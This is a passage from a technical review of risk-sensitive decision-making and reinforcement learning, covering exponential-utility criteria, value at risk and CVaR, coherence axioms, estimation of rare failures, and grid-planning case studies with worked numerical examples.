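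The proof is short. Let Q* be the model that multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(θC) and rescales so that the total is one. Substituting it into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every Q,

E_Q[C] − (1/θ)·D(Q‖P) = R_θ(C) − (1/θ)·D(Q‖Q*).

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. For Policy A with θ = 0.0001, Q* raises the probability of a bad day from 0.001 to 0.0027. The expected cost under Q* is 127.1, the charge is 10.0, and the difference is the score of 117.2.

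It follows that if the true model's relative entropy from the designer's model is at most ε, the true expected cost is at most R_θ(C) + ε/θ. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use this to bound the probability of poor results when a policy moves from a simulator to a slightly different system. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) proves a similar equivalence, step by step, for a wider class of risk measures.

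The guarantee does not cover outcomes to which P gives zero probability, because any Q that allows them has infinite relative entropy and is excluded from the maximum. Policy B scores 115.001 because its model contains no day worse than 120. If the engineers forgot a way for the pump to fail, no value of θ will make the score reflect it.

Noorani and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained policies with a pole of length 0.5 and tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. In one comparison, average performance over the worst tenth of runs deteriorated much less for the risk-averse policies than for the risk-neutral one as the pole got longer. But policies trained to seek risk were also slightly more robust than the risk-neutral one, which the theory does not predict. Part of the gain may therefore come from the exponential objective's effect on learning.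 On a harder task with a double pendulum, the risk-averse version of the same algorithm helped only with small changes in length.

### The reservoir under a robust controller

In linear control the connection to worst-case design is exact. Take the reservoir with a quadratic cost again, with both weights equal to 1, so that each day costs x² + u², where x is the deviation of the volume and u the extra release. Suppose the inflow is normal with variance σ². The best rule still releases a fixed fraction K of the deviation, but K now depends on θσ²:

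| θσ² | Fraction released, K | Average daily cost | Daily cost of a steady error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.10 | 0.72 | 1.65 | 2.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.81 | 2.28 |
| close to 0.25 | close to 1 | close to 2 | close to 2 |

The average cost is in multiples of σ². The last column shows the cost, apart from random variation, if the inflow is always 1 unit above the designer's assumed average. The release must then also rise by 1, which requires the volume to settle 1/K above its target, at a daily cost of 1 + 1/K². At θσ² = 0.10, the controller raises the average cost by 2% and lowers the cost of this mistake by 20%. Near the limit, the changes are 24% and 45%.

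A steady error is the most harmful disturbance for these rules, relative to its size. H-infinity control, the main method of robust control for linear systems, aims to limit the harm from the worst disturbance. Peter Whittle developed the risk-sensitive theory in the 1980s, including for systems the controller only partly observes, and Keith Glover and John Doyle connected it to H-infinity control in 1988. Smith and Chapman note that, over an unlimited period, the exponential criterion gives the same controller as a standard H-infinity design, the minimum-entropy controller.

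The relative-entropy formula explains the limit at 0.25. Shifting the mean of a normal inflow by d has a relative entropy of d²/(2σ²), so the charge is d²/(2θσ²). If the controller releases a fraction K ≤ 1, a steady shift causes harm of at least 2d² a day. With a larger K, a shift of the same size that changes sign every day causes harm of more than 2d² a day. Once θσ² exceeds 0.25, the charge is smaller than the harm from one of these shifts, so larger shifts raise the score without bound. Over a long enough period, every such rule then has an infinite score, and the criterion can't be used to choose between them. Engineers sometimes call this point neurotic breakdown.

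K also changes when the disturbances grow. If θσ² is 0.05 and the inflow's standard deviation doubles, θσ² becomes 0.20 and K rises from 0.67 to 0.88. If θσ² starts at 0.10, the same doubling raises it to 0.40, where no solution exists. A controller that updates its estimate of σ² during operation needs a fallback for when there is no solution.

### Infinite scores and the choice of θ

Breakdown can also occur in nonlinear systems. If the probability of a loss above c falls only as a power of c, then E[exp(θC)] is infinite for every positive θ, even if the mean and variance are finite, as they are when the probability falls as 1/c³. This is easy to miss in a simulation because any finite sample has a finite average. The score keeps rising as the sample grows and includes larger losses. Capping the loss, for example at the value of everything behind the dam, makes the score finite, but the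 score may then depend mostly on the cap.

Even when the score is finite, θ is hard to set. Policy A scores 117 at θ = 0.0001, 3,237 at 0.001 and 9,409 at 0.01. The criterion also depends on the scale of costs, so doubling every cost has the same effect on the choice of policy as doubling θ.

One aid to choosing θ is a bound that the Stanford slides derive:

P(C ≥ c) ≤ exp(θ(R_θ(C) − c)).

For Policy A and a cost of 10,100, the bound is 37% at θ = 0.0001 and 0.10% at θ = 0.001. The true probability is 0.1%. A designer concerned about a particular disaster can choose the θ that gives the tightest bound, though the bound is only as reliable as the model.

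Treating θ as a weight on variance can mislead. Smith and Chapman optimised a simulated thermostat for a room that should stay between 20 and 21 °C, and ran each policy 10 million times. When the room started at 19.8 or 20 °C, raising θ from almost zero to 30 lowered the variance of the total cost and raised its mean, as expected. When it started at 20.5 °C or above, the trade-off was trivial, and beyond a narrow range of θ both the mean and the variance rose. The criterion may accept both increases in exchange for less severe extreme costs, so this is not necessarily a fault, but someone who raised θ to get steadier costs would have made them more variable. Wang and Chapman found no work that formally measures the error of the mean-variance approximation for such systems.

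Smith and Chapman also ran into a numerical problem with the thermostat. When they added a constant to every cost to make the costs non-negative, the calculation became unstable above θ = 4, even though this shift should not change the best policy.

### Training with exponentials

Learning from samples makes these problems worse. At θ = 0.001, the bad day accounts for about 96% of E[exp(θC)] for Policy A. A batch of 1,000 simulated days has a 37% chance of containing no bad day, in which case the estimated score is 100 instead of 3,237. Policy updates based on such estimates are usually too small and occasionally enormous.

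*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) shows that training with an exponential objective can fail even without a neural network. The test used a 10-by-10 grid with a cliff, where each move cost 1, a fall cost 10, and a move went astray with probability 0.2. With θ = 1, the learned policy took a longer path away from the cliff. With θ = 10, which gives a fall a weight of exp(100), a 44-digit number, the values exploded and the policy never reached its destination.

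Their method, rsEAC, makes three changes to an actor-critic algorithm:

1. The critic learns the logarithm of the exponential value, so the network never has to output a huge or tiny number.
2. The program divides the critic's updates in each batch by a common factor and limits the exponent that remains. One sample's scaling factor can then be at most about 150 times another's.
3. The actor follows the slope of the critic's logarithmic estimate, which contains no exponential.

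On the pole-balancing task, an ordinary exponential critic learned a good policy for only one of four risk settings, while the stabilised critic did so for all four. The task's dynamics are deterministic, so this result is about numerical stability, not how well the critics handle risk.

To test risk sensitivity, Granados and Pacheco added random noise to the scores of three simulated robots in part of each track. The noise averaged zero and had a standard deviation of 10 for two robots and 7 for the third. Over ten training runs per task, rsEAC learned to spend little time in the noisy areas. It beat the earlier exponential method of Noorani and colleagues on all three robots. It did about as well overall as the per-step variance method of Zhang and colleagues, and better on Ant, the most complex robot.

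The comparison with the earlier exponential method was slightly uneven. The preprint of *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* reports choosing θ for rsEAC from 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.05, but trying no value below 0.01 for the earlier method, although smaller values are more stable. It also acknowledges that θ needs tuning for each task and that its remedies may not stabilise training in every setting.

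The robot experiments did not test the criterion's main advantage. The added noise was normal, and when such noise is independent, the exponential criterion is just a variance penalty. With θ = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 10, each step in the noisy area adds a penalty of 0.5. A rare failure with a very high cost, like Policy A's, would be a better test. It would also show how much protection the limit on the exponent removes, since the limit reduces the influence of the samples with extreme costs.

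## Measuring and limiting the worst outcomes

Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) are easier to discuss than θ because a designer sets them with a percentage, whereas few people could tell whether θ = 0.0001 is a sensible setting for a water company. VaR is the cost that a policy exceeds with probability 1 − α. CVaR is the average cost over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. With α = 99%, VaR is the cost at which the worst 1% of days begins, and CVaR is the average cost of those days.

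Policy A at the pumping station usually costs 100, but it costs 10,100 on one day in a thousand. A tenth of its worst 1% of days are therefore bad days and the rest are ordinary, so its CVaR is

0.1 × 10,100 + 0.9 × 100 = 1,100.

Policy B costs 110 or 120 with equal chance, so its CVaR is 120, which is lower than A's. But A has the lower VaR, at 100 compared with 120 for B, because A's bad days are too rare to reach the 1% mark. B has the lower CVaR whenever the average covers less than the worst half of days.

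For a normal distribution, the choice between the two measures hardly matters. At α = 99%, VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and CVaR is 2.67, so both amount to a penalty on the standard deviation. The choice matters when the tail has an unusual shape, as it does under Policy A.

### Two designs that fail equally often

Limiting the probability of failure is equivalent to limiting value at risk (VaR). The cost stays at or below a threshold with probability of at least α exactly when VaR at level α is no higher than that threshold. Chance constraints on power lines work this way, so they limit the probability of an overload but not its size.

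Rockafellar and Royset show what this can hide. Picture a part that must carry a load of 100. In one design, its strength is normal with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 15. In the other, its strength lies between 98.4 and 175.8, and the probability density rises in a straight line from the bottom of that range to the top. (The paper prints the peak at the bottom, which must be a slip, because the failure probabilities would then differ by a factor of almost 100.)

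Both designs fail with a probability of about 0.043%. When the design with bounded strength fails, it is short by 0.5 on average and never by more than 1.6. When the normal design fails, it is short by 3.9 on average, and by over 5 in more than a quarter of cases. If a small shortfall bends the part and a large one breaks it, the bounded design is much safer.

Rockafellar and Royset suggest replacing the failure probability with a buffered version, the share of worst outcomes whose average equals the limit. This measure is stricter than the plain failure probability. It is 0.11% for the normal design and 0.10% for the bounded one. Because these figures are close, an engineer who cares about the size of a shortfall should also look at the average shortfall.

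Failure probabilities are also hard to optimise. In a simulation, most small changes to a policy leave the number of failed runs the same, and the rest make it jump, so a program that improves the policy in small steps has no slope to follow. The average loss in the worst runs changes gradually, so the program can follow its slope instead.

### A formula that a program can minimise

CVaR looks hard to compute, because the program first has to find where the tail begins, and that point moves whenever the policy changes. In 2000 Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula that avoids the problem:

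CVaR_α(C) = min over q of { q + E[max(0, C − q)] / (1 − α) }.

Setting q is like setting money aside in advance. Any cost above q is an overrun, and at α = 99% each euro of overrun counts as 100 euros. For Policy A, the total is lowest when q is 100, at 1,100 euros, compared with 6,050 when q is 50 and 1,910 when q is 1,000.

Raising q by one euro costs one euro and saves P(C > q)/(1 − α) euros of expected overrun charges. This is worth doing until the probability of an overrun falls to 1 − α, which happens when q reaches VaR. At that point the formula equals VaR plus the average excess over VaR in the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, which is CVaR.

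A program can therefore adjust q and the policy together. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), a paper on offsetting losses from financial options, does this with a neural network. The program simulates a batch of runs, averages their overruns above q, divides by 1 − α and adds q. It then changes q and the network's weights to lower the result. If each run's cost is a convex function of the decisions, the whole problem is convex too.

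Letting the threshold q vary with the cost distribution can separate options that a fixed threshold ranks equally. Rockafellar and Royset compare a cost distributed uniformly between −1.5 and 1 with one distributed uniformly between −8 and 2. The expected overrun above a fixed budget of zero is 0.2 for both. CVaR, taken here as the average over the worst fifth of outcomes, favours the narrow range, at 0.75 against 1 for the wide one. A designer who considered only CVaR would therefore give up the wide range's much lower average cost.

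### The coherence axioms

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and colleagues proposed four axioms for measures of financial risk. A measure that satisfies them is coherent:

- **Monotonicity:** if one option costs at least as much as another in every case, its score is at least as high.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a fixed cost of 10 to every outcome adds 10 to the score.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every cost doubles the score.
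- **Subadditivity:** the score of two costs taken together is never higher than the sum of their separate scores.

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) argue that robots should use risk measures that satisfy these axioms. They imagine a certification agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover any costs the robot may cause. A robot that costs more in every case should not need a smaller deposit, and adding a fixed fee of 10 euros should raise the deposit by 10 euros. Measuring costs in cents instead of euros should multiply the deposit by 100. Two robots together should not need a larger deposit than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.

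VaR breaks the last of these rules. Suppose a company runs two independent pumping stations under Policy A and uses α = 99.9%. Each station alone has a VaR of 100. The chance that at least one fails on a given day is about 0.2%, which is above the 0.1% cutoff, so their combined VaR is 10,200. The company could reduce its reported VaR to 200 by treating the stations as separate businesses and adding their VaRs. With CVaR, combining the stations lowers the total, because each has a CVaR of 10,100 alone and the pair has a CVaR of about 10,210, compared with 20,200 for the two added separately.

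Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example of how VaR ignores the size of the worst losses. One option leads to a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The other leads to a loss of 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. At α = 70%, VaR is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR chooses the second, despite its 20% chance of losing 10 billion. They also note that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, moved from VaR to CVaR for market risk.

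The exponential criterion is monotone but fails positive homogeneity and subadditivity. The mean-variance objective fails both of those properties and is also not monotone, as policies C and D showed. Majumdar and Pavone list it as failing translation invariance too, but it satisfies that property, because adding a fixed cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

CVaR satisfies all four axioms. Monotonicity follows from its definition. If one option's loss is at least as high as another's in every case, each of its quantiles is at least as high, and so is the average of the highest ones. But CVaR can rate two policies equally even when one is better. At α = 99%, policies C and D both score 100, although D's loss is only 60 half of the time. Minimising CVaR alone therefore doesn't favour D. Adding a small weight on the mean does, and the combined measure remains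 coherent.

The axioms are open to dispute. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity means much for low-level control, where a walking robot may have one penalty for leaning and another for looking the wrong way but cannot do one task without the other. Positive homogeneity is easy to accept when only the currency changes, but harder when the size of the disaster does. A flood that costs ten times as much may do more than ten times the harm if it bankrupts the only company that can repair the dikes. A designer who uses CVaR has to include that extra harm in the cost itself.

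### Doubt about the model as risk aversion

Every coherent measure is also a worst-case average over a set of altered probability models. For CVaR the set has a simple description:

CVaR_α(C) = max over Q of E_Q[C],

where Q may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/(1 − α), as long as the probabilities still add up to one. To make the average as high as possible, Q gives the maximum multiple to the most expensive outcomes until it runs out of probability. At that point it has covered exactly the worst 1 − α share and ignored everything else.

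In an example by Rockafellar and Royset, a system produces a loss of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise no loss. A risk-neutral designer scores it at its expected loss, 0.1. A second risk-neutral designer suspects that any probability in the model could be up to five times too low, so they raise the probability of loss to 0.5 and score the system at 0.5, which is its CVaR at α = 80%.

This gives a practical way to choose α. An engineer who cannot say how risk-averse the public is may still be able to estimate how far off a failure rate could be. For Policy A, α = 99% means preparing for a bad day that is 100 times as likely as the model predicts, with a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.001. The expected cost is 1,100, as before. If the engineer thinks a factor of five is enough, α = 80% gives an expected cost of 150 for A and 120 for B, so B is still the better choice.

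CVaR caps the change to each probability, whereas the exponential criterion charges a price for it.

### The worst season, the worst step and the worst day

A controller incurs losses over time, so a designer has to decide which loss the percentage α applies to. Suppose a pump has a 10% chance of an overload each day, each overload counts as a loss of 1, and α is 90%. The table shows four scores for a 30-day month. In one column, overloads are independent from day to day. In the other, the pump overloads every day in one month out of ten and never in the rest, and the controller learns on the first day which kind of month it is.

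| Score | Independent overloads | Overloads all in one month in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the month | 3 | 3 |
| CVaR of the month's total | 6.1 | 30 |
| CVaR applied at each step | 30 | 30 |
| CVaR of a single day | 1 | 1 |

**CVaR of the whole run** is the average total loss across the worst runs, such as the worst months. It suits totals such as an annual budget, flood damage over a season, or accumulated wear on a machine. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) names ease of interpretation as the main appeal of measures like this, which assess risk at a fixed point in time.

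A drawback of limiting the average cost of the worst outcomes is that a plan can fail now even though it is certain to pass once more information arrives. Suppose a regulator averages over the worst half of outcomes and sets a limit of 100. A season is equally likely to be dry or wet. A dry season always costs 100, while a wet one costs 120 a quarter of the time and 80 otherwise. Once the weather is known, the average is 100 in either case, so the plan passes. Before the weather is known, the worst half consists of all the 120s and some of the 100s, so the average is 105 and the plan fails. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with the same structure.

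The best policy also depends on the cost so far. With q fixed, the controller minimises the expected amount by which the final total cost exceeds q. After a cheap start, only rare disasters could still push the total over q, so the controller concentrates on those. Once the total is above q, every further euro counts the same, and the controller is risk-neutral for the rest of the run. If one flood has already pushed the total above q, a reservoir controller would therefore stop taking special care to avoid a second.

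A 2011 method makes CVaR easier to calculate by adding the cost so far to the state, but it gives the program useful feedback only at the end of a run. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) spreads this feedback over the run without changing the objective, and proves that the calculation converges. Its tests cover only problems small enough to store in a table. Other methods, which split the calculation using the altered-probability form of CVaR, can fail. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failures to how these methods assign risk to later states. The assignments must be consistent with one another but sometimes are not.

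**CVaR applied at each step** is calculated backwards from the last day. Each day's score is that day's loss plus the CVaR of the next day's score. This keeps the ranking of plans consistent over time, because a plan that scores better in every state tomorrow also scores better today. The method suits a controller that re-plans often and must not reverse its earlier rankings. Majumdar and Pavone recommend it for sequential decisions, though they acknowledge that the final score is hard to interpret.

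It can also be extremely cautious. In the table, it gives 30 for independent overloads, as if the pump failed every day of the month, which has a 1 in 10^30 chance of happening. The result also depends on how often the controller makes decisions. With five steps of six days instead of 30 steps of one day, the score for the same pump falls from 30 to 10.9. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) proves that this is unavoidable for measures that average CVaRs at different levels. Among these measures, only the mean is consistent over time in every setting.

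A popular shortcut is to learn the distribution of the remaining cost and, in each state, choose the action with the lowest CVaR. Moghimi and Ku (2026) warn in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures for online and offline reinforcement learning* that the resulting policy may not be optimal for either the CVaR of the whole run or CVaR applied at each step.

**CVaR of single periods** measures how bad a bad day is. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a system that has settled into steady operation. The paper's program learns from one continuous run, without a model of the system. To find the 99% VaR, it keeps an estimate and adjusts it after each day. It raises the estimate by 0.99 of a small step if the day's loss was higher than the estimate, and otherwise lowers it by 0.01 of a step. The estimate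 settles where 1% of days exceed it. Meanwhile, the program learns the value of each action and gradually shifts the policy towards the best ones.

In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, their method came closer to the best achievable CVaR than an earlier method did. The proof shows only that the program converges to a locally best policy once it is already close to that policy. This measure suits limits that apply to each hour or day separately. As Wang and colleagues point out, it cannot distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters, and both score 1 in the last row of the table. A battery can handle one bad hour much more easily than ten in a row, so its operator would need another check for clusters.

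Discounting also affects single-period measures. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a failure 500 days ahead has almost no effect on an average. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies CVaR to the results of individual steps and also treats the time of a step as random. If the CVaR level α is close enough to 100%, the measure reflects a very bad step even when it is far in the future.

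### Learning the whole distribution

A distributional critic estimates a set of quantiles of the remaining cost, not only its average. To learn the 95% quantile, the program penalizes an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. The estimate then settles at the value that 5% of costs exceed.

Moghimi and Ku combine such a critic with the formula for CVaR. For costs, their method works as follows:

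1. Add the cost so far and the current discount factor to the state, so that the policy can respond to them.
2. Run the policy and update the critic's quantiles. The distribution of the remaining cost should match today's cost plus the discounted distribution from tomorrow on.
3. Read VaR from the distribution for the start of the run, and set q to it.
4. Hold q fixed, and change the policy to lower the expected overrun above q. This is an ordinary average, so standard learning methods can handle it.
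5. Repeat from step 2.

If the program solves each step exactly, the score never gets worse from one round to the next. The same procedure works for a weighted mix of the mean and CVaR, which addresses the indifference to savings. Moghimi and Ku report that their algorithms consistently beat earlier risk-sensitive methods in trading and robot tasks. In the robot tasks, a robot that moved too fast or exceeded an angle limit had a 10% chance at each step of receiving a large penalty. A program encounters many penalties at that rate, so these tests provide little evidence about rare failures.

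The number of quantiles limits what a critic can represent. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, which is common, the highest is the 98.4% quantile. For Policy A, all 32 would be at or very close to 100, so the critic would not represent the bad day even after millions of simulated days. It would need more than 500 quantiles for one to fall on the bad day.

In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) used 32 quantiles for a simulated robot that had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles and restricted areas. They added a penalty when the CVaR of the safety violations exceeded a threshold. Over 100 test runs, the robot reached 448 goals with this penalty, compared with 239 without it and 329 with a penalty on the average violation.

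However, the average cost of violations was 0.05 both with and without the CVaR penalty, so performance improved but safety did not. Enwerem and colleagues note that the sampled violation costs contained almost no extreme values. As they describe the method, the penalty also uses costs already stored in memory, which changing the network's weights cannot alter. It is therefore unclear how much the penalty contributed to the improvement.

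### CVaR as a constraint

A designer can minimise the ordinary cost and require the CVaR of a separate safety cost to stay below a limit, instead of adding CVaR to the objective. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early algorithm of this kind. Earlier methods limited the average safety cost, which can let individual runs exceed the limit often. For example, suppose a robot can move at each of two steps, each move earns a point and adds 1 to its safety cost, and the limit is 1.95. If the robot moves with a probability of 90% at each step, its average safety cost is 1.8, which is within the limit. But it moves twice in 81% of runs, and its safety cost in those runs is 2, which is over the limit.

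Their algorithm, WCSAC, has one critic for the task and another for the safety cost. The safety critic learns a mean and a variance, assumes that the distribution is normal, and computes

CVaR = mean + k·σ,

where k is 1.75 for the worst 10% of outcomes. The policy minimises the task cost plus a weight times this CVaR. When CVaR is above the limit, the program raises the weight, and when it is below, the program lowers it. A designer therefore sets a limit on safety cost and does not have to guess the right weight.

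Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal near a hazardous area. Each step inside the hazard counted as 1, and the limit was 15. The table gives averages over 300 test runs.

| Constraint during training | Task cost | Safety cost | Safety cost in the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.97 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
| Average safety cost | −0.27 | 14.3 | 141.8 |
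| CVaR of the worst 90% | −0.56 | 4.2 | 31.4 |
| CVaR of the worst 50% | −0.19 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 0.43 | 1.4 | 14.3 |

Limiting the average safety cost made the worst runs worse than setting no limit. The robot usually avoided the hazard, but a few runs went badly wrong and accounted for almost all of its safety cost. The strictest CVaR constraint cut the safety cost of the worst runs by 90%, but it also had the worst task performance of the five.

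The risk level does not explain the whole improvement. A constraint on the worst 90% of runs did far better on every measure than a constraint on the average, even though the two are almost the same. The experiment used only three training runs per method, so chance may have played a part.

The formula's weak point is that it assumes a normal distribution. This fits the robot's safety cost poorly, because the cost was close to zero in most runs and very high in a few. For Policy A, the formula gives 952 at the worst 1%, close to the true value of 1,100, but at the worst 0.1% it gives 1,174, when the true value is 10,100. A distributional critic avoids the assumption, but only if it has enough quantiles and its training data includes enough failures.

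### How many runs it takes to see a rare failure

All of these methods learn about the tail from examples, and for serious failures there are hardly any. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per run, the chance that 10,000 runs contain none is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 90%.

Completing 10,000 runs without a failure is therefore weak evidence of safety. By the usual rule, after n runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 3/n. For 10,000 runs, this upper bound is 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the true value.

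If a failure occurs in one of every 100,000 runs on average, it takes about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Estimating its probability with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 failures, and so about 10 million runs. If each run takes a minute, that is 19 years on one processor, or a week on a thousand. A company might accept this once, for a finished policy, but training changes the policy thousands of times, and each version would need its own estimate.

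Small samples also tend to make an optimiser's chosen policy look safer than it is. With 1,000 runs and α = 99.9%, a single run, the worst one, determines the estimate of CVaR. An optimiser that compares many policies on such estimates tends to pick one whose failures happened not to occur in the sample, so a team should test the final policy on fresh runs.

### Making failures more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating an altered system in which failures happen more often, then weighting each run by the ratio of its true probability to its altered one. Suppose the alteration raises the failure probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Then 10,000 runs produce about 1,000 failures, each with a weight of 0.0001. The standard error is about 3% of the estimated failure probability, and ordinary simulation would need more than 100 million runs to match it.

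To get this benefit, an engineer has to know what causes the failures. If the simulator makes storms more frequent but the real danger is a stuck sensor in dry weather, dry runs become rarer and the dangerous ones may not appear at all. The estimate is then too low, and its calculated error can be misleadingly small. Long runs cause another problem. If the program alters the weather on each of 90 days, each run's weight is the product of 90 ratios, and a few runs with huge weights can dominate the result.

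### Extrapolating from moderately bad runs

Extreme-value theory uses the moderately bad runs, which are plentiful, to estimate the very bad ones. The program picks a high threshold u and looks at how far the costs above it exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if u is high enough. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ. The tail is bounded when ξ is negative, falls off exponentially when ξ is zero, and becomes heavier as ξ rises. CVaR is then approximately

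u + σ/(1 − ξ) · [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ],

where s is the probability of exceeding u divided by 1 − α.

CVaR depends heavily on ξ. Suppose 5% of runs exceed u, σ is 10 and α is 99.9%, so that s is 50. CVaR is then 49 above the threshold if ξ is 0, 87 above it if ξ is 0.2, and 174 above it if ξ is 0.4. These values of ξ are difficult to tell apart with a few dozen excesses. A lower threshold provides more data, but the theory may not apply there.

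*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, October 2026) extended this method to neural networks. An earlier version recomputed the estimate once for every parameter of the policy, which is impractical for a large network. The new version computes all the slopes in one calculation. It chooses the threshold with statistical tests and reverts to the ordinary CVaR estimate if no threshold passes. It fits ξ from the mean and variance of the excesses with a formula that always gives a value below 0.5, so it underestimates the danger when the true tail is heavier than that.

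The main test comes from finance. A trader has sold an option that pays out if a share price rises far enough, and buys or sells the share every day to offset losses on the option. Rare jumps in the simulated price cause very large losses. Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained one policy with the ordinary estimate and another with extrapolation, both at α = 99.9%. They tested each on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of option payouts.

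| Trading loss | Ordinary estimate | With extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths: average | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths: 95% quantile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary paths: largest | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| Extreme paths: average | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths: 95% quantile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths: largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The policies performed almost identically on ordinary paths, but extrapolation cut the average loss on extreme paths by 43%. The advantage persisted across training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. Ordinary testing can miss much larger losses. In the table, the largest loss on the extreme paths was more than twice the largest on 100,000 ordinary ones.

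However, in a separate comparison over four training runs, both methods ended with about the same CVaR at 99.9%, the quantity they were meant to minimise. A policy can lose less when the price jumps and still lose as much in its own worst cases, which may occur on other paths. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that the gain on extreme paths does not show an equal reduction in overall risk. Both sets of test paths also came from the same simulated market as the training data, so the experiment did not test what happens when the model of the tail is wrong.

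### Failures that the simulator lacks

None of these methods can find a failure that is missing from the simulator. More runs only repeat the events it already contains, and importance sampling only makes some of them more frequent. Even if CVaR multiplies an event's probability by 100, a missing event still has a probability of zero. Extrapolation can predict a flood higher than any in the sample, because large floods resemble smaller ones, but it cannot predict seepage under a dike if every simulated failure was an overflow.

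The error in a simulated CVaR has no limit. In the simulator, Policy B's CVaR never exceeds 120. Suppose the real station has an unmodelled fault that occurs on one day in 10,000 and causes a loss of 500,000. Policy B's true CVaR at 99% is then about 5,100, which is worse than the 1,100 the simulator gives for Policy A. Engineers have to look for such faults outside the simulator, for example by checking incident records or deliberately causing failures on a test rig. They then have to add any fault they find to the model.

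## What tail protection costs on average in grids, water and cooling

In simulated power grids, risk-averse planning has cut shortages by 60% to 85% and raised average costs by about 1% to 35%. The increase depends largely on whether the system has a cheap way to prepare for shortages and on how well the planner's model matches the conditions that follow.

### The price of each step

Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, planned the backup for a grid that relies on offshore wind. In their model, 13 gas plants with a total capacity of 21 gigawatts supply whatever the wind does not. Their combined output can change by only 1.5 gigawatts an hour, so when the wind drops quickly, the operator may have to curtail demand, which means cutting off some customers. In the model, a unit of curtailed energy costs 30 times as much as a unit of gas power.

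The model divides net demand, which is demand minus wind power, into four levels, and the chances of moving between them vary over the year. Khojaste and colleagues estimated these chances from hourly demand records and wind speeds for 2006 to 2020. They then compared seven plans:

- One risk-neutral plan minimises the average hourly cost.
- Two plans minimise the CVaR of the hourly cost, at 90% and 99%.
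- Four plans minimise the average cost but limit curtailment. One caps the yearly amount, one caps the share of hours with any curtailment at 0.5%, and two forbid curtailment for two or three hours in a row.

The CVaR plans are hard to compute directly. Even for a plan that repeats every 24 hours, a commercial solver that had run for a day still had a gap of more than 17% between its best plan and its bound on the best possible one. If the threshold q in the CVaR formula is fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. Khojaste and colleagues proved that the best q is always one of the hourly costs that can occur, so their algorithm tries these costs in increasing order and stops once higher values cannot give a better plan.

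They tested the plans on 17 years of data, from 2006 to 2023 without 2014. Plotting total cost against total curtailment gives a trade-off curve, and its slope is the price of a little more protection. A plan that another plan beats on both counts does not belong on the curve. This rules out the risk-neutral plan, because the cap on the share of hours led to 33% less curtailment at a slightly lower cost. From there, each step buys less protection for the money:

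| Step along the curve | Curtailment avoided (GWh) | Extra cost | Extra cost per GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the cap on hours to the cap on yearly curtailment | 624 | 376 | 0.6 |
| From the yearly cap to CVaR at 90% | 1,444 | 20,259 | 14 |
| From CVaR at 90% to CVaR at 99% | 1,796 | 44,880 | 25 |

These prices are in addition to the curtailment cost of 3 per gigawatt-hour already in the model. An operator should therefore prefer the 90% plan to the yearly cap only if avoiding a lost gigawatt-hour is worth at least 17, almost six times the model's figure. For the 99% plan, it must be worth at least 28.

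Much of the jump in price probably comes from the objective. CVaR at 90% counts only the worst tenth of hours, so saving fuel in the other hours does not improve the plan's score. The plans with limits still minimise the average. A weighted mix of the mean and CVaR might have given similar protection for less money.

At some point, improving the policy no longer adds protection. With 13 gas plants, no plan could rule out curtailment altogether, and the grid needed a fourteenth.

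### Caution that pays for itself

The 17-year totals don't show how sharply the results differed between the years Khojaste and colleagues used to fit the model and the three years that followed. The table shows changes from the risk-neutral plan.

| Plan | Cost, 2006–2020 | Curtailment, 2006–2020 | Cost, 2021–2023 | Curtailment, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 90% | +13.7% | −38% | +0.2% | −91% |
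| CVaR at 99% | +37.8% | −74% | +23.6% | −99% |
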